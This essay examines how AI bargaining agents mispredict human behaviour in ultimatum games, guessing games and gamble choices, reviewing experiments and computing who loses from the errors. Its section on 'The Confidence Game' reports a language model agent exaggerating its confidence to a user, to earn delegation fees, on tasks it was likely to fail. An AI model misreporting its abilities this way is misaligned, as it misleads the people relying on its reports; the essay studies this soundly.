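# What people lose when AI agents expect them to be more rational than they are

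## What it means to overestimate human rationality

An AI agent that bargains with people, plans joint work with them or sets rules for them has to predict what they will do. Sometimes it expects them to be more calculating than they are. Suppose a firm has an agent divide 100 dollars with a stranger. The agent offers the stranger an amount, and if the stranger refuses, neither the firm nor the stranger gets anything. The agent reasons that 5 dollars is better than nothing, so it offers 5 and expects the stranger to accept. The stranger is insulted and refuses, so both sides get nothing. An offer of 40 dollars would probably have left both better off.

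An agent overestimates people's rationality when it predicts choices closer to the rational benchmark than the ones people actually make. The benchmark is the choice of someone who maximises their own expected money payoff, makes no reasoning errors, and expects everyone else to do the same. "Rational" is a technical term here and doesn't imply approval. Someone who gives up 5 dollars rather than reward a stingy offer departs from the benchmark, but may understand exactly what they are doing.

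People already bargain with AI agents that could overestimate their rationality. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) gives several examples: Walmart's chatbots negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, a bot named Nibble haggles with customers of the clothing retailer ASOS, and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu has a bargaining agent for its buyers and sellers. Other agents negotiate for consumers. As Fu and colleagues point out, such an agent usually bargains for another person or firm, called its principal. The person on the other side is the counterpart. The agents' forecasts of what people will do may be wrong in this way, since *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models predict more rational choices between gambles than people actually make.

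### Two games and their equilibria

The division of the 100 dollars is an ultimatum game, which Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) first studied in the laboratory in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. Two players play a single round. The proposer offers a way to split a sum of money, and the responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The ultimatum game has many. Suppose the responder's strategy is to refuse anything under 40 dollars, and the proposer offers 40. The proposer would get nothing by offering less and would keep less by offering more. The responder has no reason to change either. The same argument works for 10 dollars or 70, so the Nash equilibrium alone hardly narrows down what to expect.

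Game theorists narrow the set of equilibria by reasoning backwards from the last move. Once the proposer has offered 39, a responder who cares only about money will take it, whatever they threatened beforehand. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is one in which every threat would be carried out, so it rules out threats to refuse 39 or even 1. The proposer therefore offers the smallest possible positive amount, one dollar if the players deal in whole dollars, and the responder accepts. (An offer of zero is also an equilibrium if the responder accepts when it makes no difference to them.) Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* that an economically rational responder accepts any share above zero.

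Real proposers behave differently. In the 1982 experiment, according to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer was 37 percent of the sum and the most common was an even split. When the players returned a week later, the average fell to 32 percent, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

The number-guessing game, or p-beauty contest, tests a different part of the benchmark. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to p times the average of all the numbers, where p is a fraction that everyone knows. If p is 2/3, the target cannot exceed 66.7, because the average cannot exceed 100, so a number above 66.7 never does better than 66.7. If everybody sees this, nobody goes above 66.7, and the target cannot exceed 44.4. If everybody sees that too, the target cannot exceed 29.6, and each further step lowers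 the limit toward 0. For any p below 1, the only Nash equilibrium is for all players to choose 0.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play the game for a prize of 20 German marks, about 13 dollars. With p = 2/3, the average first choice was 36.73. Nobody chose 0, and only 6 percent chose a number below 10. An agent that expected the others to play the equilibrium would have chosen 0 and lost. The best choice, given what the others actually chose, was about 25.

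The same groups then played three more rounds, with the results written on the blackboard after each. The median choice in each group fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the last. Zero was still not the best reply in any round. The equilibrium predicts people's choices poorly when they are new to a situation and better as they gain experience. This matters for an agent that deals with most of its counterparts only once.

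### Three errors that look alike

An agent that predicts people will match the rational benchmark assumes that they want only money, reason as many steps ahead as the problem allows, and carry out their decisions without error. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong while the other two hold, and each needs a different correction.

Refusing 5 dollars reflects what people want. The responder moves last, so they have nobody to predict, and the only arithmetic is comparing 5 with 0. If an engineer changed the agent to assume people have less foresight, it would still offer 5, because even a short-sighted person who cares only about money takes 5 over nothing. The agent needs a better account of how people value an unequal split.

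In the guessing game fairness has little to work on. The prize is the same size whoever wins it, and what keeps people away from 0 is how they think about each other. The level-k model describes this. A player at level 0 picks without any strategy, and the average of such picks is 50. A player at level 1 replies to level 0, a player at level 2 replies to level 1, and in general a player at level k chooses

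50 × p^k

With p = 2/3, this gives 33 for level 1, 22 for level 2 and 15 for level 3, and it reaches 0 only in the limit. In Nagel's sessions with p below 1, almost half of all first choices were near level 1 or level 2, and no more than a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) reports the same pattern across many later experiments, with most people at levels 1 to 3. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) uses a variant in which each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, and an average of 1.5 steps fits the data from many games.

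These numbers don't measure intelligence. Crawford and colleagues think people stop early mainly because they expect others to, though they call the evidence on this inconclusive. A game theory professor who understands the equilibrium perfectly, and who also knows the other players, writes down a number near 25. In simple games, even a person who thinks only one or two steps ahead often makes the equilibrium choice, so an agent that predicts that choice will often be right.

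Slips are the remaining possibility. About 10 percent of the first choices in Nagel's sessions with p = 2/3 were above 67, where no amount of cleverness about the other players can justify them. Some of those people presumably misread the rules or did not try. A quantal response describes behaviour of this kind: people choose better options more often, but not always. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built it into game theory, and in its usual form the probability of choosing option a is

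P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / Σ exp(λ·u(b))

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a and the sum runs over all the options b. The number λ sets the precision. At λ = 0 people choose at random, and as λ grows they approach the exact best reply. In a quantal response equilibrium the players also know that the others slip, and allow for it. The contrast with limited reasoning is therefore a clean one, as Camerer and colleagues note: in their own model people reply exactly to mistaken beliefs about others, and in a quantal response equilibrium they reply inexactly to correct ones.

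Anyone diagnosing an agent can mistake slips for a concern about fairness. If a responder wants only money and λ is 0.1 per dollar, the formula predicts that they will refuse an offer of 5 dollars about 38 percent of the time and an offer of 40 dollars about 2 percent of the time. An observer who saw people refuse low offers and accept decent ones would probably conclude that they dislike unfairness. But when there are only two options, the formula always gives the better one a probability of at least one half, however low λ is. If most people refuse 5 dollars, slips cannot be the whole explanation.

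A good fit alone isn't enough to tell the three errors apart either. Crawford and colleagues cite a proof that a quantal response equilibrium can match any data set with one observation per player and game, if the modeler can freely choose how the slips are distributed. Telling the errors apart takes data from several games, or from one game with several sizes of offer.

### When a wrong forecast costs something

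A forecast can be badly wrong and do no harm. Nagel also ran sessions with p = 4/3, where the chosen numbers rise and everyone choosing 100 is an equilibrium. Only 16 percent of the players chose 100 in the second round, so an agent that expected all of them to do so would have been wrong about the other 84 percent. But the agent would have chosen 100 itself, which was the best choice in that round.

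The error has to change what the agent does before anybody pays for it. The cost is then

V(a*) − V(a)

where a is what the agent did, a* is what it would have done with a correct forecast, and V is the average payoff from each action given how people really behave. V can stand for the payoff of the principal, of the counterpart or of anyone else affected. For some of them the cost may be negative, which means that they gained from the agent's mistake.

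People may behave differently towards an agent than towards each other, and a correct forecast has to describe how they behave towards the agent. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a guessing game in which the same people played against other people and against language models. In a three-player version with p = 2/3, they chose 0 in 4.2 percent of cases against people and in 15.3 percent against the models. They played against people first, so practice may explain part of the increase. Still, an agent that relies on data about how people treat each other could mispredict how they will behave towards it, even if the data are accurate.

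Camerer and colleagues calculated how much people would have earned by using different forecasts of other players' choices in five sets of experiments. In one set, made up of games whose equilibrium requires the players to randomise, the subjects earned 328 units. Someone who knew how often the other players chose each option, and chose the best reply, would have earned 708. Someone who chose the best reply to the Nash equilibrium would have earned 311, less than the subjects did. Someone forecasting equilibrium would therefore have earned 397 units, or 56 percent, less than someone with a correct forecast. In another set, from experiments by Cooper and Van Huyck, the difference was 48 units out of 664, about 7 percent.

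Camerer and colleagues use what the subjects earned unaided as their baseline, and the equilibrium forecast does better than that in four of the five sets. A firm deciding whether to replace an average negotiator with an agent may reasonably use this comparison. But it doesn't show the loss from the forecast error, because an agent can earn more than the average person and still earn far less than it could have with a correct picture of people.

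The ultimatum game shows how the loss is divided. Calculating it requires an acceptance curve, which gives the share of people who accept each size of offer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 percent of people accept 5 dollars, 95 percent accept 40 dollars, and no other offer earns the principal more than the 40-dollar offer.

| | Offer of 5 | Offer of 40 | Cost of offering 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
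| Principal's average payoff | 19 | 57 | 38 |
| Counterpart's average payoff | 1 | 38 | 37 |
| Both together | 20 | 95 | 75 |

Most of the surplus, the total gain that an agreement creates for all sides, is lost. The principal bears about half of the loss. The counterpart loses nearly as much, though it didn't make the error, and a firm that tracks only its own results will miss that part. In the guessing game, an agent that writes down 0 gives up its principal's chance of the prize, but the prize isn't lost because another player wins it.

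A refusal can also harm people who have no part in the bargain. If the 100 dollars represent the gain from a supply contract, the supplier's workers may lose shifts and the buyer's customers may have to wait for goods.

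## Measuring what an agent expects of people

To measure how much people lose from an agent's wrong forecast, an assessor has to know what the agent expects people to do, what the agent does, and what people actually do. The measurement takes four steps.

1. Ask the agent for a forecast. Describe the situation and the people in it, and ask what share of them will choose each option.
2. Put the agent in the same situation and record its choices, many times over and with several wordings of the instructions.
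3. Collect data on people in that situation, if possible people who know that they are dealing with an agent.
4. Work out the best reply to those people and compare the agent's choice with it.

Many studies leave out the last step and compare the model's choice with the average person's. This comparison is misleading in games where players try to outguess each other. In Nagel's guessing game, an agent that understood the students perfectly would have chosen a much lower number than they did on average. A researcher who compared only those two numbers would have wrongly concluded that the agent expected the students to reason like game theorists.

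The forecast and the choice need separate records because an agent can forecast well and still act badly. Let a be what the agent did, b the best reply to its own stated forecast, and r the best reply to how people really behave. With V as the average payoff, as before, the agent's total shortfall splits in two:

V(r) − V(a) = [V(r) − V(b)] + [V(b) − V(a)]

The first bracket is how much an agent loses by acting on the wrong forecast. The second is how much it loses, or occasionally gains, by not acting on its forecast.

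### Forecasts of choices between gambles

Gambles are a simple test because the rational benchmark can be calculated with arithmetic. A 50 percent chance of 10 dollars has an expected value of 5 dollars. Someone who maximises expected money would therefore take it over a sure 4 dollars, but many people prefer the sure 4 dollars.

Liu and colleagues started from a collection of 13,006 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people. They dropped the problems that hid the probabilities or gave no feedback, which left 9,831. In three separate tasks, the models predicted which gamble a person would choose, predicted what share of people would choose each gamble, and chose as if they were participants themselves. They answered directly in one condition and reasoned step by step first in the other. The table shows how closely the predictions of single choices correlated with expected value and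 with people's choices. A correlation of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and 0 means there is no relation.

| Model (release) | Expected value: direct | Expected value: step by step | People: direct | People: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (April 2024) | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | not tested | 0.76 | not tested | 0.58 |
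| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

People's choices between gambles correlate 0.48 with expected value. GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions of those choices correlate 0.94 with it, which amounts to predicting that people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97 percent of the problems. When GPT-4o chose for itself, the correlation was 0.92.

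When the models answered without reasoning first, they made a different mistake. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of human choice to GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers. In the best-fitting theory, the forecaster usually expects people to weigh probabilities correctly but sometimes ignores the probabilities altogether. An assessor who tests an agent only on quick answers could therefore miss an error that the same model makes when it reasons.

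Reasoning also brought the forecasts a little closer to people's choices, as the last two columns show. But the models then gave the same answer every time, which amounts to an all-or-nothing forecast that everybody or nobody would take a gamble. If 60 percent of people take it, a forecast of 100 percent correctly identifies the more popular choice but is off by 40 percentage points. The mean squared error, which penalises large misses, was higher with reasoning in three of the four models that Liu and colleagues tested both ways. An agent that sets a price or an offer needs to know the share, which is why the procedure has models forecast shares. Even on that task, GPT-4o's step-by-step forecasts correlated 0.85 with expected value, so the all-or-nothing answers explain only part of the error.

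The wording of the prompts probably also explains some of this. They described people as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". That isn't false, since the real participants earned a bonus of a tenth of their winnings, but it leaves out other things people might care about, such as avoiding a loss. Taken literally, it suggests that people will choose the option with the higher expected value. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o what a monkey would choose. Its step-by-step forecasts for the monkey correlated 0.63 with the choices of real people, while its forecasts for men and women of various ages correlated only 0.53 to 0.55.

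These experiments date from April and May 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the forecasting tasks on models from late 2026. Newer studies mostly record what models choose for themselves. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and GPT-5.1 (November 2025) are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Their choices correlated between 0.86 and 1 with those of a player who maximises expected payoff. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) correlated below 0.5. People correlated at 0.14, but this figure isn't comparable with the 0.48 above, because Ge and colleagues used only three pairs of gambles and picked ones on which people tend not to maximise expected payoff. By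 comparing related open models, they traced the difference between reasoning and conversational models mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also reports that reasoning models from several families maximise expected gains by default.

A model that maximises expected value in its own choices may still correctly predict that people won't. These results are therefore a reason to test whether newer reasoning models overestimate people's rationality, but they don't show that the models do. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) points to progress in predicting human behaviour, some of it with models that were not specially prepared. It also warns that a model can match people's choices without reaching them in the same way. Such a model may match people on one set of problems and fail on the next.

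### Why people may not notice the error

Liu and colleagues also tested what models infer about people's preferences from choices they have already made. They used material from a 2017 experiment by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, in which participants ranked 47 choices between bags of candy by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular candy. For example, someone who takes a bag with one black candy over a bag with four other candies must like black a lot, but taking the only bag available shows nothing about a person's preferences. The models compared the choices two at a time, and Liu and colleagues built a ranking from the results.

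With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.97 with the human one. When electric shocks replaced candy, the correlation was 0.87. The human candy ranking correlated 0.98 with the ranking of a mathematical model that assumes a rational chooser. People seem to interpret other people's choices as rational even though their own choices often aren't.

This could hide the error from anyone who relies on their own judgment to check an agent. Suppose an agent predicts that most customers will switch to the cheaper contract because it saves them money. A reviewer without sales figures compares the prediction with their own picture of customers. If that picture is also too rational, the prediction looks right. Developers who train models on human ratings could reward the mistake. The 0.97 measures agreement with people, not accuracy. If the customer took the black candy out of habit,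 the model and the reviewer would both be wrong about what the customer likes.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly on Liu and colleagues' material. They didn't ask people to predict choices in the 9,831 problems or to judge the models' forecasts. The explanation is plausible, though, because they cite an experiment by Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), who found that people expect others to be less influenced by fear or love of risk when choosing between gambles than they really are. An assessor can avoid the problem by scoring forecasts against recorded choices rather than anyone's impression of them.

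### The guessing game, scored against the best reply

In the guessing game, models have to act on what they expect of people. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) took 16 scenarios from five published sets of experiments and had five models play each one 50 times, which gave 4,000 answers. The scenarios differ in the fraction p, the number of players, the kind of average that sets the target, and the description of the opponents. The models were GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-4o mini (July 2024), Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). They mostly chose lower numbers than people had, and the paper concludes that models tend to see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players see theirs.

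The best reply gives a different picture. Suppose the other n − 1 players average m and the agent chooses x. The average of all n numbers is then ((n − 1)m + x)/n, and the agent hits the target exactly if

x = p·((n − 1)m + x)/n

Solving for x gives

x = p(n − 1)m / (n − p)

Nagel's students averaged 27.05 with p = 1/2, so the best reply in a group of 18 players is 0.5 × 17 × 27.05 / 17.5, or about 13.1. With p = 2/3 they averaged 36.73, and the best reply is about 24.0. This is slightly less than 2/3 of 36.73, which is 24.5, because the agent's own low number pulls the average down. Some groups had only 15 members, which changes the best replies by no more than 0.1.

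The same formula works for two more of the scenarios, which come from a 2008 experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel. The players were first-year students and audience members at game theory conferences, again in groups of 18 with p = 2/3.

| | Nagel's students, p = 1/2 | Nagel's students, p = 2/3 | First-year students, p = 2/3 | Conference audience, p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 27.05 | 36.73 | 29.31 | 18.98 |
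| Best reply | 13.1 | 24.0 | 19.2 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.72 | 16.22 | 20.56 | 15.34 |
| GPT-4o | 20.42 | 22.01 | 26.10 | 20.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.58 | 22.24 | 23.74 | 21.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.17 | 14.86 | 23.32 | 7.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.00 | 2.80 | 15.94 | 0.72 |

Of the 20 model averages, 18 are below the human average, but only 11 are below the best reply. The other 9 are above it. Against Nagel's students with p = 1/2, Claude Sonnet 4's average was close to the best reply, GPT-4o's was 7 points too high and Llama 4's was 11 points too low.

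The formula can be run backwards to find the average each model would have had to expect for its number to be the best reply. GPT-4o's 20.42 is the best reply to students who average 42, but they actually averaged 27. If GPT-4o was acting on a forecast, it expected the students to be less rational than they were. Llama 4's 2.00 is the best reply to students who average about 4. Llama 4 overestimated people's rationality in all four groups, while the two GPT models underestimated it in three of the four. All five models overestimated the rationality of Nagel's students when p was 2/3, although the GPT models missed by only about 2 points. These results contradict the general claim that models expect people to be too rational, because whether they do depends on the model and the people.

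An agent that misses by 2 points may still win, since the prize goes to whoever comes closest. A complete measure would be the agent's chance of winning, but calculating that requires the individual numbers people chose, not just their average.

The prompt makes the results harder to interpret. Alekseenko and colleagues told the models that they belonged to the same group as their opponents and had the same skills, knowledge, intelligence and education. A model that takes this seriously might try to play like an ordinary student, in which case the human average is the right standard, whereas one that tries to win should aim for the best reply. GPT-4o's 20.42 falls between the two standards and could have come from either approach. An assessor who wants to know what an agent expects of people should leave that description out of the prompt.

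Small changes in wording also changed the numbers the models chose. When Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average against Nagel's students with p = 2/3 rose from 22.24, just under the best reply, to 33.52, far above it. When they presented the game as a television show, Llama 4 averaged exactly 0 in 10 of the 16 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 varied less, averaging 12.72, 11.72 and 10.48 across the three prompts against Nagel's students with p = 1/2.

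The description of the opponents mattered even more. In one pair of scenarios, the opponents had scored high or low on a cognitive reflection test, a short quiz in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. With p = 2/3, GPT-4o chose 8.60 on average against the high scorers and 30.44 against the low scorers. The adjustment is in the right direction, since high scorers do choose lower numbers. But because the description changes the agent's forecast, an assessor has to describe the counterparts exactly as the agent's instructions will describe them in use. The agent may forecast quite different behavior for "customers" than for "experienced buyers".

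A model can choose a high number without forecasting that people will choose high ones. With two players and p = 2/3, the lower number always wins, so 0 is never worse than any other choice, whatever the opponent does. Against first-year students, the five models still averaged between 18.66 and 25.96. In one answer, GPT-4o mini started from 50, took two thirds to get 33, took two thirds again and settled on 22. No model recognised in its explanations of the two-player games that 0 was safe. The models missed this consequence of the rules, and a better account of people would not have helped them.

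Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models on the game with p = 2/3 in October 2025 and varied only the kind of opponent. Against people, the median choice was 21.8 for GPT-5 (August 2025), 21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). Against other AI models, 12 of the 28 models had a median of 0 after choosing clearly higher numbers against people, so they don't expect everyone to play the equilibrium. Kim reads the difference as a sign of self-awareness, but different expectations of different opponents are enough to explain it. Kim gave neither the size of the group nor any details about the people. If they resembled Nagel's students, the best reply would be about 24. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude would then have overestimated people and chosen 2 to 4 points too low.

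Older models tended to err in the other direction. In Kim's tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) chose 50 whoever the opponents were, which is the number for someone who doesn't reason about the others at all. Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) chose 33. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* reports that ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both from 2023, also chose 50 in a three-player game.

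The newer models may do well partly because the game is famous. Its typical results appear in textbooks, and 22 is the standard choice for a player who thinks two steps ahead. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models reproduce known solutions to well-known games rather than working them out. An agent that recalls how students play this game may have nothing similar to recall when it negotiates a supply contract. An assessor should therefore include situations that are unlikely to appear in the agent's training data.

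### Games in which models fall short of people

Teo's paper also reviews 15 studies from 2022 to 2026 that compare how models and people play games. The models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. Some of these differences put models further than people from the rational benchmark. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of cases and people in 37 percent, so people were closer to the benchmark. In games that reward coordination, models did worse than people. In one study of ultimatum bargaining, models with stronger reasoning came closer to the equilibrium.

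The review is useful for seeing what has been studied, but it is weak evidence of how large the effects are. Teo relied largely on abstracts and could seldom extract comparable effects, and two of the 15 studies had no human participants. Nearly all of the studies compare what models do with what people do, so they don't show what the models expected people to do.

Models sometimes reason less deeply than people, too. Alekseenko and colleagues cite Gao and others (2024), who found this in a money request game. Each player asks for an amount between 11 and 20 and receives it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other earns a bonus of 20, so players gain by thinking one step further than their opponent.

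In rock-paper-scissors, models can lose to an opponent that people beat. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) matched people and six models against simple bots. Four of the models were from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, o1 and DeepSeek-V3) and two were from early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7). One bot repeated its move after a loss and switched to its opponent's last move after a win. Against this bot, people won an average of 6.42 more rounds than they lost, while the models lost an average of 6.44 more than they won. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost 20.33 more than it won.

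Overestimating an opponent's rationality can't explain that result. A player who expected a perfectly rational opponent could have chosen among the three moves at random in the equilibrium proportions. Under the payoffs that Zheng and colleagues used, this breaks even on average against any opponent. The models did worse because they fell into patterns of their own and didn't pick up the bot's. Against a bot with a different rule, the models had 4.50 more wins than losses, compared with 2.01 for people, so the weakness isn't general.

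Some differences between models and people appear only over repeated rounds, so an assessor who tests only the opening round would miss them. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran six sizes of Qwen 2.5 (September 2024) through the guessing game and a public goods game. In the public goods game, four players each decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so the group gains from contributions but each player earns more by keeping their own tokens. People start by contributing about half and give less as the rounds go by, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size.

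Teo also compared the whole spread of choices with human data, not just the averages. Changing a model's randomness settings could partly reproduce the variation in people's choices, but not the mixture of shallow and deep reasoning behind it. For many decisions, the spread matters as much as the average. A seller who knows only that customers will pay $50 on average can't tell whether a price of $55 would lose a few of them or nearly all.

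### When the forecast and the action come apart

Some agents act on wrong expectations of people. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a language model agent reported its confidence before each task to a user, who then decided whether to delegate the task. The agent earned a fee for every delegated task, even if it failed, so it had a reason to exaggerate. Its reputation for honesty and skill affected whether the user would delegate again.

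Arghal and colleagues inferred the agent's forecast of delegation by asking what payoff it expected in the current round from each possible report and dividing the answer by the fee. In situations where the user was certain to delegate after a report of high confidence, the agent put the chance of delegation at 0.678 on average. It also overestimated how fragile its reputation was. It acted sensibly given these expectations, choosing the report with the higher stated payoff in 95 percent of the cases where the two payoffs differed. The second bracket in the formula above was therefore small, and the loss came from the forecast.

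The user in this experiment was a computer rule that reasons perfectly, and the agent wrongly expected it to hesitate to delegate. This is the opposite of the error that Liu and colleagues found. Real people may not delegate as readily as the rule does. The agent's mistake probably also helped the user. In situations where the theory predicts that the agent will always exaggerate on a task it is likely to fail, it did so only 72 percent of the time.

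Other models have usable information and don't act on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024), Qwen3 32B (April 2025) and gpt-oss 20B (August 2025) in games with hidden information. In one game, the model repeatedly chose between two actions. Its opponent had a fixed habit, such as choosing the first action 70 percent of the time, which the model had to work out from past rounds. The researchers asked the model to estimate the habit. They also trained a probe, a simple statistical tool, to predict the habit from the model's internal activity.

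In four of five tests, the probe's reading was more accurate than the model's own answer. A probe can in principle do the inference itself, so Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple tool on the raw facts in the prompt. It came close to the probe on the opponent's habit, which is little more than a count of past moves. It did hardly better than chance on two harder questions, so for those at least, the model's internal activity contained something the prompt alone did not supply. A player that acted optimally on the probe's readings would have earned more than the model in about 95 percent of the games. Writing those readings into the prompt influenced the models' choices but didn't reliably raise their payoffs.

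The opponents were programs and other models, so we don't know how large this gap between belief and action is with human counterparts. The gap still limits what either half of the test can establish alone. An agent may have better information than its poor forecast suggests, or it may forecast well and ignore the forecast when it acts. Similarly, working backward from GPT-4o's guess of 20.42 in the guessing game gives an expectation of 42 only if GPT-4o was responding to what it expected. Alekseenko and colleagues could have settled this by asking the models for a separate forecast of the average, but they did not. Retraining a model on human choices may improve its forecasts, but if the loss comes from the second bracket, the agent will keep making the same offers.

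## The cost of a single offer that people reject

When an agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, a refusal ends the negotiation, because neither side can make a counteroffer. The loss from offering too little therefore depends on the acceptance curve, which shows how likely people are to accept an offer of a given size. Economists have been collecting data on this curve since 1982.

### What people offer and what they refuse

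Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*. On average, proposers offered 40.4 percent of the money and responders refused 16.2 percent of the offers. This refusal rate is a poor guide to how people respond to low offers, because most of the offers were fairly generous. *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis of 96 ultimatum results from 29 countries, reports that most responders refuse offers of 20 percent of the money or less.

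Results vary a lot from place to place. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite average offers of 26 percent among 21 participants in Peru and 51 percent among 11 in Japan. When they grouped the studies by region, they found no significant difference in what proposers offered, but Asian responders refused similar offers significantly more often than American ones. *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, from the textbook publisher CORE Econ, describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers refused offers of 30 percent. An agent that learned its acceptance curve from American students would expect too many of those farmers to accept.

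Unlike Nagel's players in the guessing game, responders don't get closer to the rational benchmark with practice. In *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, Cooper and Dutcher (2011) found that experienced responders accept high offers more often and refuse low offers more often.

People are more willing to accept low offers when the sum is larger. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) summarises an experiment that Andersen and others ran in villages in Northeast India, with 916 participants and sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sums grew, proposers offered smaller shares and responders refused low offers less often. The effect on offers is small in Oosterbeek and colleagues' data. Going from the smallest sum to the largest, relative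 to national income, lowers the average offer by less than 6 percentage points.

Some experimenters ask responders in advance for the lowest offer they would take, and Oosterbeek and colleagues found refusal rates about 13 percentage points higher in those studies. An acceptance curve built for an agent from those answers may therefore be too pessimistic about real offers. People also refuse fewer low offers from a computer than from a person who profits from them. An agent that bargains for a principal is a computer, but somebody profits from its offers, so neither the data on computers nor the data on people fit it exactly.

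### Where refusing becomes the better choice

Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed a simple model of people who dislike unequal splits. Suppose a responder gets x dollars out of 100, the proposer keeps 100 − x, and x is less than half. The responder values this outcome at

x − a(100 − 2x)

The term in brackets is how far the responder falls behind the proposer, and a is the weight they put on it, often called envy. Refusing is worth 0, so they accept if this value is at least 0, which means

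x(1 + 2a) ≥ 100a

x ≥ 100a / (1 + 2a)

Someone with a = 0 accepts any offer, as the rational benchmark requires. The lowest acceptable offer is 25 with a = 0.5 and about 33 with a = 1. It never reaches 50, however envious the responder is, because an even split leaves nothing to envy. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) gives 0.6 to 1.0 as the typical range of a for people, so their lowest acceptable offer is typically between 27 and 33.

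The formula also gives a responder's envy weight from the offers they refuse. A responder who is indifferent between accepting and refusing x has a weight of x/(100 − 2x), and one who prefers to refuse has a higher weight. If almost half of the Kenyan farmers refused 30, then almost half had a weight above 0.75. If most people refuse 20, most have a weight above one third.

Each person in this model has a sharp threshold, but people's weights differ, so the proportion who accept rises gradually with the offer. The model omits the effect of large sums. Each person's threshold is the same percentage of 10 dollars as of 10,000, whereas the Indian villagers became more willing to accept a small share when it was worth months of wages.

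### The loss in dollars

Suppose the agent dividing 100 dollars in the earlier example offers 10 instead of 5, and that 30 percent of people accept, which is again an invented figure. As before, 95 percent would accept an offer of 40, the best offer.

| | Offer of 10 | Offer of 40 | Cost of offering 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's average payoff | 27 | 57 | 30 |
| Responder's average payoff | 3 | 38 | 35 |

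An agent offers 10 instead of 40 only if it expects to earn more than 57 by doing so, which means it must expect more than 63 percent of people to accept (57/90). An agent that expected 60 percent to accept, twice the true rate, would still offer 40, so no one would lose anything because of the error.

Of 100 responders, 30 would accept either offer, assuming that anyone who would accept 10 dollars would also accept 40. They get 10 dollars instead of 40, so each loses 30 dollars to the proposer. Another 65 would have accepted 40 dollars but refuse 10. In each of those bargains the two sides together lose 100 dollars, 40 of which would have gone to the responder. The last five would refuse either offer, so they lose nothing by the agent's mistake.

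The 65 who refused 10 dollars have a complaint, even though they preferred to have nothing, because the agent's mistake deprived them of an offer of 40 dollars that they would have taken.

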